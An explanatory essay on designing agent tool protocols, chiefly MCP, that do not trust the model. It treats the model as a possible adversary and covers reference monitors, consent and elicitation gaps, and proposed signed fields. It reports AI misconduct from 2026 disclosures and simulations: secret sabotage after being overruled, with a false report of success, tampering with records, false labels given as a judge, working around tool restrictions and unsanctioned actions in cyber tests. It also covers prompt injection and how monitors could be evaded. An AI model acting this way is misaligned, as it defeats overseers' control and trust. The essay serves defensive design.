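# Designing Agent Tool Protocols That Do Not Trust the Model

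## How agents call tools, and what it means to distrust the model

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model proposes. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can read files, send messages, change records or spend money, and it keeps going until the task is done or it needs human input. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes this process as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats.

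Agents need a common way to reach the programs they use. One widely adopted open standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic created and later donated to the Linux Foundation. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main software kits when the maintainers released a new version on 28 July 2026.

Standards of this kind guard mainly against hostile servers, planted text and outsiders. They protect much less against a model that works against the person it is supposed to serve. Some designers now plan for that case by following what can be called the untrusted-model assumption, which requires a system to stay safe whatever the model intends.

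### The agent loop

Ordinary software sits between the model and the outside world, sending the model text, reading its output and carrying out its requests. Engineers call this software the harness, or the host in MCP. It connects the model to tool servers, which are programs that offer functions an agent can call.

Suppose a company runs a support agent that is allowed to read one project's tickets and issue refunds of up to $50. An employee asks it to sort out ticket 4417.

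1. The harness sends the model the employee's request and a list of tools. Each entry in the list has a name, a description and a schema, which sets out the arguments the tool accepts.
2. The model writes text. Part of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here the model asks to read the ticket.
3. The harness picks the call out of the text, wraps it in a protocol message and sends it to the server.
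4. The server does the work and returns a result, in this case the customer's complaint about a broken kettle.
5. The harness adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another call or a final answer.

On the next pass the model decides to refund the kettle. In the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out, the request looks like this (the example leaves out some required metadata):

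```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "ticket": "4417", "amount_usd": 38 }
  }
}
```

The model chose the tool, the ticket and the amount, and the harness supplied the rest. The missing metadata identifies the client software and the protocol version but does not include the employee's own words. So the refund server receives a ticket number and a sum, but nothing that shows whether the employee wanted this refund.

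The model also cannot contact the server directly. Its text has no effect until the harness acts on it, and Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and consent. This allows a check between the model's decision and its effect.

### The trusted computing base

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for its security to hold. Security engineers try to identify these parts and keep the base small. "Trusted" here means that the system's security depends on a part, however trustworthy anyone thinks that part is.

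Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, illustrate the idea with the no-execute bit. This hardware flag marks a region of memory as data, so that the processor never runs its contents as instructions. Defences against whole families of attack can rely on it because it works every time. They ask the reader to imagine building the same defences on a no-execute bit that works with some probability.

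The $50 limit shows how a language model can become part of the trusted computing base. The company could write in the model's instructions that it must never refund more than $50, but then the limit holds only as long as the model obeys. The company could instead program the refund server to reject any larger amount, so that the limit holds even if the model submits a request for $5,000.

Christodorescu and colleagues give several reasons not to depend on the model. The same prompt can produce different outputs. Nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a policy, although engineers can prove this for some conventional programs. And a check that correctly denies 99% of unauthorised requests still leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about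 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. Real attackers can do better than blind repetition by using optimisation methods to search for inputs that look harmless but cause a violation. Christodorescu and colleagues judge that provable defences that rely on the model may be impossible.

Moving the limit into the server means that enforcing it no longer depends on the model. The model still decides who gets a refund and how often. Two hundred wrongful refunds of $50, each within the limit, would total $10,000. A designer who does not trust the model has to examine each such decision and ask what happens if the model makes it as badly as possible.

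Distrusting the model does not require believing it is harmful. Web browsers confine the scripts on almost every page they load, even though most are harmless, because nobody can tell in advance which ones are harmful.

### Four causes of a harmful call

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about a coding agent that works with fewer approval prompts, distinguishes four ways a harmful tool call can come about.

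**Error.** The agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. The support agent might refund ticket 4471 when the employee meant 4417.

An agent **over-reaches** when it understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. The support agent, if told to make a customer happy, might refund five old orders.

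**Subversion** is when an outsider turns the model against its user, usually through prompt injection, in which the model obeys text in a document or tool result as if the user had written it. For example, a customer could put a line in a ticket telling the agent to refund all of that customer's earlier purchases. An outsider can also subvert the model by tampering with its training, but this is slower.

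A **scheming** model pursues its own aims and hides them from the people in charge. This concealment separates scheming from plain error and makes it much harder to detect, as The Decoder explained in its account of a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research.

The refund server can receive the same well-formed request for $50 or less in all four cases, but some defences work against only one or two of them.

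| Defence | Error | Over-reach | Subversion | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions, questions back to the user | Helps | Helps | Little use | No use |
| Filter for planted instructions | No use | No use | Helps against injected text | No use |
| Reading the model's written reasoning | Helps | Helps | Often helps | Helps only if the reasoning is candid |
| $50 limit inside the refund server | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
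| Access key that opens one project's tickets | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Anthropic's engineers similarly argue that the defence in their own product is to block the action, whatever the cause. But the blocker in auto mode is itself a language model, a classifier that judges whether the user authorised each risky call. Its designers tuned it to catch error and over-reach, and it let through 17% of 52 real cases of over-reach. That figure is weak evidence of how well it would catch scheming, because a scheming model would choose calls that were likely to pass the check. A detector's measured accuracy does not carry over from one cause to another, a problem that a fixed limit on the amount avoids.

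The reason a model made a call matters again once the call has been stopped. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, observe that a model which misses a harm needs different safeguards from one which recognises it and acts anyway. Auto mode tells the agent why each call was refused so that it can look for a safer path. An honest model can use this explanation to correct itself, but a scheming model could use it to learn which calls get refused.

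### How usual definitions leave the model out

Computer security has mostly assumed an attacker outside the system. Cryptographers define this attacker precisely through a game, in which an imaginary attacker has certain powers, such as choosing the inputs, and wins if the system breaks a stated rule. The system is considered secure if no attacker with realistic computing power wins noticeably more often than a fixed baseline.

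The game carries over to language models with one adjustment. Models sometimes give bad answers when nobody is attacking them, so the definition has to subtract that background rate. Let *p* be the probability that the system behaves acceptably when left alone. Then

advantage = P(unacceptable result under attack) − (1 − *p*)

and a secure system is one that keeps the advantage close to zero for every permitted attacker. The attacker may inspect the model, plant text in its context or corrupt its training data. The attacker is never the model. Now take a support agent that misdirects one refund in a hundred to serve some aim of its own. With *p* at 0.99, the term 1 − *p* absorbs those refunds, and the agent passes as secure. On this way of dividing the subject, harm that begins in the model belongs under "safety" and counts as a shortcoming. Hostile intent is something only people have.

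Schemes that verify an agent's plan before it runs can have a related gap. One model writes a program to carry out the task, and a separate checker must prove that the program obeys a set of rules. Proofs about arbitrary code are very hard, so the first model has to cooperate by writing code that is structured and documented well enough for the checker to follow. A scheming model has no reason to do this. If the checker rejects everything it cannot prove, an uncooperative model produces an agent that is useless but does no harm that the rules cover. If the checker is another language model that can be persuaded to accept an unproven program, security depends partly on the first model's cooperation.

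People closer to practice also tend to focus on risks other than scheming by the model. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a growing body of work that treats the model as an "untrusted (or at best, probabilistic) component", which is close to the assumption discussed here, but their 11 case studies all concern attacks by outside adversaries. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published in April 2026, Anthropic singled out misread intent and prompt injection as the risks that come with agents' autonomy. It expected both to intensify and did not list scheming alongside them.

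### What developers reported in 2026

That choice was easy to defend in the spring. The auto mode engineers listed a misaligned model among their four causes. They tested every release for misalignment but said they did not currently see it in practice.

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported on a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, the company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed, and it paused access. The same month, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached the real systems of other organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed a review of 141,006 test runs. The company saw "no evidence" that a model in the incidents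 was pursuing a goal of its own. It judged the incidents closer to harness and operational failures than to failures of alignment, the fit between a model's conduct and its developers' intentions.

Less than six weeks later, in September, Anthropic changed part of that assessment. It added a fourth incident and identified two forms of misalignment across the cases: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way favours continuing, and recklessness. Researchers had re-run one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the middle of its transcript, with clearer signs that its targets were real. Its actions hardly changed until the signs became unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what it had written. The company still found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

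For a protocol designer, the fact that Anthropic had to correct its first judgment may matter more than the verdict it reached. Anthropic had full transcripts, could replay them, and had tools for examining the model's internal activity, yet it still misjudged the model's state of mind at first. It also found that some of its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the surroundings as simulated. A harness that must decide immediately whether to forward a call has far less information.

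More disclosures followed in the autumn. OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour and promised to track misalignment regularly, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). The company did not think the industry had solved these problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Moon's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covered smaller incidents with minimal real-world effect, but several bear directly on tools. In some cases Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and in others it got around the limits of its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the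 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, running without its usual cyber safeguards, took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

In its own analyses, Anthropic judges most of this conduct to be closer to over-reach than to scheming. Simulations provide better evidence of models knowingly working against the people in charge and hiding it. Lynch and colleagues looked for such failures in fictional workplaces, using an automated auditor to run each scenario with models from six developers. They distinguish harmful compliance, where a model helps its user do wrong, from agentic misalignment, where it acts on its own motive against the user's instructions.

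In one scenario, an agent at an AI laboratory has objected to an experiment and been overruled by the project lead. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs, and in 8 more it intervened and told the team. In the transcript the researchers examine most closely, it reported a successful run and admitted the change only when asked directly. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered secretly in 1 of 20 runs. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, but many of them openly overrode the team, including Claude Opus 4.6, which did so in 13 of its 20 runs.

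In a second scenario, a company founder asks an agent to tidy up records that would expose a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. DeepSeek V4 acted in its user's interest at the expense of investors, so a design that protects only the user's wishes would have let the calls through.

A third set of experiments is relevant to any system that uses one model to check another. Models were asked to judge whether an agent in a transcript had followed its operator's instructions. The agent had refused on ethical grounds. When told that a truthful label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label in 85.6% of calls. When told that a truthful label would have the opposite effect, it did so in 16.7%. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the 85.6% to 6.7%, largely because the model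 then declined to give a label. A second model placed in front of the refund server would therefore need the same scrutiny as the first.

These rates are weak evidence of how often such things happen at work. Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios until failures appeared, and adjusted them more for some models than for others. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned that it might be in a test. The results are fairly secure evidence for the smaller claim that current models can act this way when a situation pushes them towards it.

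Developers' forecasts differ from those of some of their own staff. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely. It lists as a limitation that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. In November, Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026) described interviews that the news site Axios held with at least 24 sources, who were much less comfortable. One researcher expected that models smarter than their makers would be able to deceive them. Unnamed employees' predictions are weak evidence about today's systems, but a protocol written now will probably have to serve later models too.

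### What distrust costs

The main objection to the untrusted-model assumption is that frequent checks make an agent less useful. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it worth having. Frequent checks also tire people. Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic's engineers warn that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention.

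Christodorescu and colleagues describe a problem that better prompts would not solve. Restricting an agent to the permissions a task needs requires knowing what those are, and a request in plain language seldom specifies them. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, and nothing more. The user then asks for a summary of the issue. The permissions now have to change, but the agent's context may already contain text from strangers. Clearing the context first would be secure but would discard what the agent had learned.

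Supporters of distrust reply that most of its controls are worth installing even for an operator who finds the idea of a scheming model absurd. The $50 limit stops a misplaced decimal point from causing a large payout. It also caps what the agent can give away in one call, whether the agent is being over-generous or following instructions that a customer planted in a ticket.

This reply is convincing for hard limits and narrow permissions. It is less convincing for precautions that ordinary mistakes would never call for, such as guarding against messages hidden in the choice between two permitted values, or having a person reconstruct from raw records what the agent has already summarised. Only the risk of deliberate harm can justify those precautions. They are probably not worth it for a refund agent with a cap on each call and another on the day's total. They could well be worth it for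 an agent that edits a laboratory's training code, the setting in which Gemini 3.1 Pro concealed its interference.

Even a thorough design protects only against harm that someone can state as a limit, and limits can't make a hostile model do good work. For example, a support agent could turn away deserving customers without exceeding a cap or touching a forbidden ticket, and the company would find out only if somebody read the refusals.

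## Where the Model Context Protocol relies on an honest model

MCP's specification describes tools as "model-controlled", and its 28 July 2026 revision sets security rules around the model's choices. Most of these rules protect a client (the part of the host that talks to one server) from a bad server, or a server from a bad client. The model works on the client's side, and the rules mostly assume that the client sends what the user wanted.

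### Who writes each message

What a hostile model can do with a message depends on whether it writes the content, reads it or reports it to the user.

| Content | Who writes it | Whom the rules guard against | What a hostile model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Server | Callers without the right credentials | Choose any tool on offer, whether or not the task needs it |
| Descriptions and annotations | Server | The server | Favour tools that the host approves automatically |
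| Call arguments | Model; the client sends them | Malformed or unauthorised requests | Put wrong values in valid fields |
| Requests for further input | Server asks, client answers | Both | Answer in the user's place, if the host allows it |
| Results | Server | The server | Misreport them to the user |
| Metadata | Client and server software | Both, since neither proves its name | Exploit the lack of any record of what the user asked for |

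A host begins by asking for the tool list. The Model Context Protocol allows a server to offer fewer tools to a caller with narrower credentials, so the company can give the support agent a key that reveals only `read_ticket` and `issue_refund`. But a model can still request a tool that is not on the list. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues at the data company Redpanda warn in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) that hiding a tool is not enough if the server will still run it.

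The server also writes a description of each tool and up to four yes-or-no annotations. These state whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless and whether the tool deals with outside parties. If the server leaves them out, the defaults assume that the tool makes destructive changes, is unsafe to call twice and deals with outside parties. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

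Even a truthful annotation gives little protection against a hostile model. If a host automatically approves read-only tools, including web search, the model could send a customer's address to the search company by putting it in a query. Model Context Protocol (2026), a March blog post on annotations, acknowledges that a tool's risk depends on what else the agent can reach. It cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", a combination that lets an outsider steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An outsider needs the untrusted content to plant instructions, but a model with its own aims does not, so a host that watches for all three together would miss the leak through web search.

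The model has the most freedom in choosing call arguments. Servers must validate all inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, which helps regardless of what the model intends. But validation mostly checks the form of the arguments, so a refund on the wrong ticket passes.

The July revision does make arguments easier for other software to check. Every request over HTTP, the web's standard transport, must now repeat the method and the tool's name in its headers. Servers reject a request whose headers and body disagree, according to the May announcement of the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway can therefore block a tool by name without reading the whole message. A server can also ask clients to copy chosen arguments into headers, but only if they are text, true-or-false values or whole numbers. A refund server should therefore take the amount in cents if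 the gateway needs to see it.

Clients should also pass errors such as "value out of range" to the model so that it can correct itself. As with auto mode's explanations, a hostile model can use these errors to find the limits, though that does little harm when the server enforces a fixed limit. In the system that Millstone and colleagues built, an agent whose call breaks policy sees only that the call failed.

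The user normally learns the result of a tool call from the model, which could report a refund it never made or omit one it did. MCP already partly addresses this by letting a server mark content as meant for the user, which a host could then display directly. The marking is optional, and it works only if the host acts on it.

In the metadata, each side reports its own name and version. The protocol does not verify these, so Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) advises against using either for security decisions. The standard fields also omit the user's words and do not identify the model or the conversation.

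### What the consent rules require

In June 2026, the front page of the draft specification said that hosts must obtain explicit consent from the user before invoking any tool or exposing the user's data to a server. But this "must" was in lower case, and the same page said that such words are binding only in capitals. The tools page used capitals, but said only that there SHOULD always be a human who can deny a call. A host that approves every call automatically could probably still claim to follow the specification.

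On its front page, Model Context Protocol states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." It recommends that implementers build consent into their own applications, but a server cannot check whether they did.

The gap is easiest to see when a server asks the user a question partway through a call, which MCP calls elicitation. Suppose the refund server wants an employee to confirm any refund above $30. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out the exchange:

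1. The client sends the call for $38.
2. The server does not pay. It returns a result marked `input_required`, with the question to put to the user.
3. The host shows the question and collects the answer.
4. The client sends the original call again with the answer attached, and the server pays.

Software companies want this feature for much the same purpose. In the Model Context Protocol's July release announcement, the head of product at the database company Supabase said the feature would let tools confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before acting.

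The answer in step 4 contains "accept", "decline" or "cancel". Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines "accept" as the user's explicit approval, but the message contains no evidence that a person gave it. If the host shows a dialog box and reports the click, the model has no part in the answer. If the host instead lets the model fill in the form, it breaks the rule that users can review their responses before sending, but the refund server receives the same word.

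A second form of elicitation, URL mode, avoids this problem. The server gives the user a link to a web page outside the client, where they deal with the server directly. "Accept" then means only that the user agreed to open the link, and the server learns the outcome from its own page. MCP's maintainers designed this mode for passwords, payments and similar secrets, but it would also suit refund approvals. The page could show the ticket and the amount as the server recorded them, with no wording from the model. The approval would no longer be independent of the agent if the agent also had a browser logged in as the employee.

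### State that passes through the model

Until July, a server could open a session and give the client an identifier, which the client's software returned in a header on each later request. The new revision removes sessions. Each request must contain everything needed to process it, so that any copy of a server can answer, and servers must not infer anything from earlier requests on the same connection.

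Applications still need to keep data between calls. A server can now store the data and give the model a handle, a short name for it, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. For example, calling `open_case` for ticket 4417 might return `case_7f3a`, which the model would then include in its refund request. The maintainers argue that this often works better than hidden session data, because the model can see a handle, reason about it and pass it from one tool to another.

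That visibility is a risk when the model is untrusted. Client software used to carry the identifier, but now the model does, and it can send the wrong handle, reuse an old one or try one it found in a customer's message. Under the Model Context Protocol's guidance, "a handle is a name, not a capability", so a server that authenticates its callers should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use what the handle names. A server without authentication can check only the handle, so it should make handles long, random and short-lived.

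The check stops the support agent from opening another team's case, but the model can still swap two cases that the agent's key covers, because both requests come from the same authorised caller. The harness is better placed to catch the swap, because it can record which handles came back during the current task and refuse any others.

A server that answers "input required" may attach a block of data called `requestState`, which the client must return unchanged with the retry. This block does not need to pass through the model, but the rules for it are stricter than those for handles. Servers must treat it as if an attacker controlled it. If it affects authorisation, access or business logic, they must protect it cryptographically and reject any copy that fails verification.

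One way to do this is to attach a tag computed with a secret key *k* that only the server holds:

tag = HMAC(*k*, user ‖ expiry time ‖ hash of the method and arguments)

HMAC is a keyed checksum, and ‖ means joining the pieces. When the block comes back, the server recomputes the tag from the request it has received. If someone has raised the refund from $38 to $48, the hash changes and the tags no longer match. The check also fails for a different user or after the expiry time. It does not stop someone from sending the same confirmed request twice before it expires, which could refund the kettle twice. A server that must act only once has to keep its own record of used confirmations. According to Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, the official Python kit handles the sealing and checking, so the tool's code sees only values that the server created.

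The protocol has no such requirement for handles, which it treats as ordinary text. This is acceptable when a handle is a meaningless label for a record on the server. But if a developer puts information in the handle, such as how much of the day's refund allowance remains, the model could edit it, so the handle needs its own tag.

A server that limits the agent to $500 a day should attach the running total to the agent's credential or the company's account. Attaching it to a session would have worked poorly even under the old rules, because a client could reset the total by starting a new session.

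### What the deprecations change

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists three features that developers should no longer adopt, although the features will keep working for at least twelve months.

**Roots** let a client give the server a list of directories to work with. The suggested replacements are tool arguments, resource addresses or the server's own configuration. When the model is untrusted, the configuration is a safer place for a limit than a tool argument, because whoever runs the server then chooses the directories instead of the model.

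**Sampling** let a server request text from a language model through the client. A refund server could have used it to get a second opinion on a suspicious claim, but the client picked the model, so the opinion might have come from the same model that made the claim. Servers should now contact a model provider directly, which lets them choose a different model and know which one answered.

**Logging** sent a server's log messages to the client through MCP. Servers that run as local programs should now write to `stderr`, the standard channel for error output, and others should use OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does. Either way, the operator can collect the records without relying on the client to keep them, which matters for any log meant to hold the agent accountable.

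The new revision also standardises the names of trace identifiers. A field called `traceparent` holds one identifier for the whole chain of work and another for the current step. If the host, the refund server and the payment system all pass it on, an investigator can join their records into one history. The field is optional and unsigned, and it can't show that a record is genuine or that none is missing.

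### Why a checker needs typed results

MCP requires each tool to have a schema for its arguments, but an output schema, which describes the tool's results, is optional and could not be declared at all until mid-2025. Most developers still leave it out. Yang Shi and colleagues measured 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers in 2026 and found that 234, about one in eight, declared one. Millstone and colleagues cite this count to explain why policy software has trouble with existing servers.

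Suppose `read_ticket` returns a customer's complaint, email address and payment details, but the support agent needs only the complaint. If the schema names a field for each item, a checker can delete the other two before the model sees them. If the tool returns a paragraph of text, the checker has to guess which words are sensitive, withhold the whole ticket or let everything through.

Millstone and colleagues found some evidence that the difference is large. In one experiment, controls on whole requests and records prevented leaks and forbidden changes in 46.7% of trials. Removing individual fields as well raised this to 69.4%.

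A schema has to be specific to be useful. The July revision allows a result to be any valid JSON, the data format MCP uses, so a developer can satisfy the rule by declaring that a tool returns "a string", which gives a checker almost no information. The count of 234 is therefore an upper limit on the number of tools with a helpful schema. For compatibility with older clients, a server that returns structured data should also include a plain-text copy, so a checker that deletes an email address from the structured data must also delete it from the copy.

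Millstone and colleagues see two remedies for servers without a schema. The developer can add a schema, or an operator can write one in separate software and keep it matched to what the server returns. Anyone can take the second approach, but it requires ongoing work because a server can change its output without notice.

### Two proposed extensions

Some researchers would rather add security to the protocol than leave it to each host. Two proposals from 2026 show how much a design depends on whether its designer trusts the model.

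*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a secure version of MCP built around a central registry. Every user, agent, server and data source gets a 32-character identity code and a digital credential, and the two ends of a connection verify each other before they exchange anything. Each call carries a "security context" that includes the chain of people and agents who delegated the task, a risk level and the sensitivity of the data. A policy engine uses this context to allow the call, deny it or allow it with conditions, such as masking part of the result.

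This would make it much harder for an impostor to pose as the refund server, but it does less to protect against the model. Hou and colleagues trace MCP's risks to outside attackers, malicious developers, insiders, injected text, design flaws and poor version management, but do not include the model's own aims. In their workflow, the calling agent fills in the risk level and data sensitivity, and their registry treats the agent and the host as one thing. One of their example policies allows a sensitive function only if the risk is below "medium" and a verified human appears in the delegation chain. That policy can work if ordinary host code sets the risk level from a fixed table, but if the model sets it, a hostile model will write "low".

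SMCP also ties its security context to a session, but MCP no longer has sessions, so the context would have to be tied to something else. Hou and colleagues support the design with worked examples and report no experiments.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026), by contrast, explicitly excludes the language model from its trusted computing base, which includes the host and its list of approved signing keys. The work began when Metere's company, Enclawed, wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail server without being able to delete a mailbox.

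Metere's design has two main parts. In the first, a server publishes a small signed document that states its identity and the sensitivity level of the data it may handle. Before using the server, the host checks that the signing key is known to it, current and authorized to vouch for that level, that the signature is valid, and that the level is high enough for the task. If the document lists addresses, the server's address must be among them. In the second part, the host keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each server. A call to any other tool fails before it reaches the network, regardless of what the server advertises or the model requests.

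| Mechanism | Against a hostile server | Against a hostile model |
|---|---|---|
| SMCP's registry and mutual authentication | Keeps out impostors | Little use, since the model works behind a genuine identity |
| SMCP's risk and sensitivity fields | Some use | None if the model fills them in |
| SMCP's signed responses | Expose later tampering, but a server can sign a lie | Let a person check the model's account of a result |
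| Metere's signed server document | Keeps out unapproved servers | Stops the model from using a server of its own choosing |
| Metere's closed tool list | Blocks tools that the server adds later | Blocks unlisted tools, but not misuse of listed ones |

Google publishes no such document for Gmail, the case that prompted the work. Enclawed instead uses its own signed connector, which skips the check of the server's document, so the closed tool list provides most of the protection. The list requires no change to MCP and no cooperation from the server.

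Metere tested the tool list by having a language model invent names to get past it, for instance with invisible characters or extra commands. The host refused all 27,025 distinct attempts and also rejected 14,378 forged server documents. The list requires an exact match, so a cleverer attacker would do no better, which makes these totals less impressive than they look. The testing was still useful for finding bugs, as it exposed an earlier version's failure to properly tie a document to the server's address.

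A competent hostile model would misuse a permitted tool rather than try to get around the list. The support agent's list has to include `issue_refund`, for example, and Metere's design does not check the ticket or the amount. He leaves it to other software to check the content of calls. He also leaves open what happens when an approved server changes how one of its tools behaves without notice.

### Should the protocol stay neutral?

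MCP's maintainers give reasons for keeping enforcement out of the protocol. Their March post distinguishes a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which somebody has to enforce. If a proposed annotation is useful only when it is true, they argue, it is a contract and belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the software that runs the tool. Declaring a tool safe in a message cannot make it safe. They would also ask what a client would do differently if it saw a proposed new field. A small protocol is also easier to adopt, and developers of autonomous agents already regard confirmation prompts as friction and prefer sandboxes.

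Work by Millstone and colleagues gives this view some support. They enforced their policies in separate software between the agent and the server, and their design does not depend on MCP. Similarly, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that a server must reject an access key issued for a different service. This rule protects the server without adding a field to the tool call.

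The reply is that a host can enforce only what the messages express. Millstone and colleagues had to write their own description of every operation and field their policies covered, and anything it omits has to be refused or governed some other way. The refund server doesn't receive the employee's request, so it can cap the amount but can't compare the call with the request. Metere adds that private solutions do not combine. If one company invents a signed document for its servers, only hosts that already support the format can use it, and only the protocol's maintainers can establish a format that everyone recognises.

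MCP's neutrality causes little trouble when one company runs both the host and the server, because MCP allows extra metadata under a company's own prefix and the two ends can agree on its meaning. It is a much bigger problem when the server belongs to someone else, because off-the-shelf software will ignore a field it doesn't recognize. The maintainers seem to be aware of this. In March they listed five open proposals for new annotations or related features, including trust and sensitivity labels from GitHub and OpenAI, and a working group was considering whether results, as well as tools, should carry annotations.

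### Fields a distrustful protocol would add

The maintainers' test is that a field should change what some recipient does, which keeps the list of possible additions short. SMCP's risk level suggests a second test, that trusted software, never the model, must write the field. Five additions pass both tests.

- **A reference to the user's request.** The host would attach a task identifier and a hash of the instruction, so that the refund server could reject a call on ticket 4471 when the registered task concerns 4417. This helps less when the instruction is as vague as "clear the queue".
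- **The source of each argument.** The host would mark whether a value came from the user, from an earlier result or from the model. A server could then accept a ticket number from the employee and question one that the model supplied.
- **Proof of approval.** The page where a person approves a call would sign a hash of the exact tool and arguments, with an expiry time and a number that works only once. The server would no longer have to take the word "accept" on trust.
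- **Labels on results.** A required output schema would mark each field's sensitivity and whether it is for the model, the user or both.
- **A signed receipt.** The server would sign a statement of what it did, and the host would show this to the user directly.

In the metadata of the kettle refund, the first two might look like this, with invented names and a signature from the host over the whole call:

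```json
"_meta": {
  "com.example/task": { "id": "task-81", "request_hash": "9c1f..." },
  "com.example/argument-sources": {
    "ticket": "user",
    "amount_usd": "model"
  },
  "com.example/host-signature": "..."
}
```

Developers have begun to build something close to the signed receipt. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, describes an open-source project called cMCP that checks each call against a policy inside a hardware-protected area of a computer and produces a signed record that anyone can verify. The Foundation cautions that this record does not prove the policy was right. Researchers with physical access to fully patched machines have also broken this kind of hardware protection, using equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract the keys that authenticate such records.

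## Checking each call at a boundary the model cannot reach

Source labels, approval proofs and signed receipts matter only if a program acts on them, and the model must not be able to influence or bypass that program. A policy boundary is such a program, placed between the model and its tools to check every call and response. The idea is about 50 years older than tool-using agents.

### The reference monitor

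In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, explained why the systems of the day could not support this safely. Their defences kept intruders out, but the new threat was a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run any program. Anderson and a panel of experts proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user behind it may do. They set three requirements:

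- It must always run. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other requirements itself.
- It must be tamper-proof. Otherwise an attacker can switch it off or change its list.
- It must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Honeywell's GCOS III operating system failed on every count. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while the operating system worked on the program's behalf, for example to handle input and output. Treating the operating system as part of the monitor would not have helped, because it had at least 200,000 instructions, too many to analyse, and testers had repeatedly broken into it. Even if they had failed, Anderson thought, the system's security would have remained unknown.

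Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder called the rule that every access must be checked "complete mediation." The rule requires a reliable way to identify who makes each request. It also requires designers to be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses an earlier decision, because the user's authority may have changed since.

They also recommended denying access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually makes the system refuse a legitimate request, and somebody complains, but a mistake in a rule that forbids access usually lets something through and may go unnoticed.

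### From memory accesses to tool calls

An agent is in much the same position as Anderson's malicious user. It has a legitimate account and can compose any request.

Complete mediation means the refund server accepts calls only from the boundary. If the agent also has a command line and can find the server's key in a file, it can issue refunds without passing any check. Responses also have to go through the boundary, because a ticket can contain a secret that would otherwise enter the model's context.

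An agent must not be able to tamper with the rules, the program that applies them or the record of which agent is calling. A coding agent that runs under the same user account as its boundary could edit the rules file. An agent could also escape strict rules by claiming to be a different agent with looser ones, so the boundary can't identify it from anything it writes.

Because the checking mechanism must be small, a language model cannot be the judge. The code that translates calls into the terms the rules use must also be small, since a minor mistake there can make a correct rule fail. For example, if a rule permits refunds of up to 5,000 cents but the refund server reads amounts in dollars, a call with the amount 5,000 passes the check and the server refunds $5,000.

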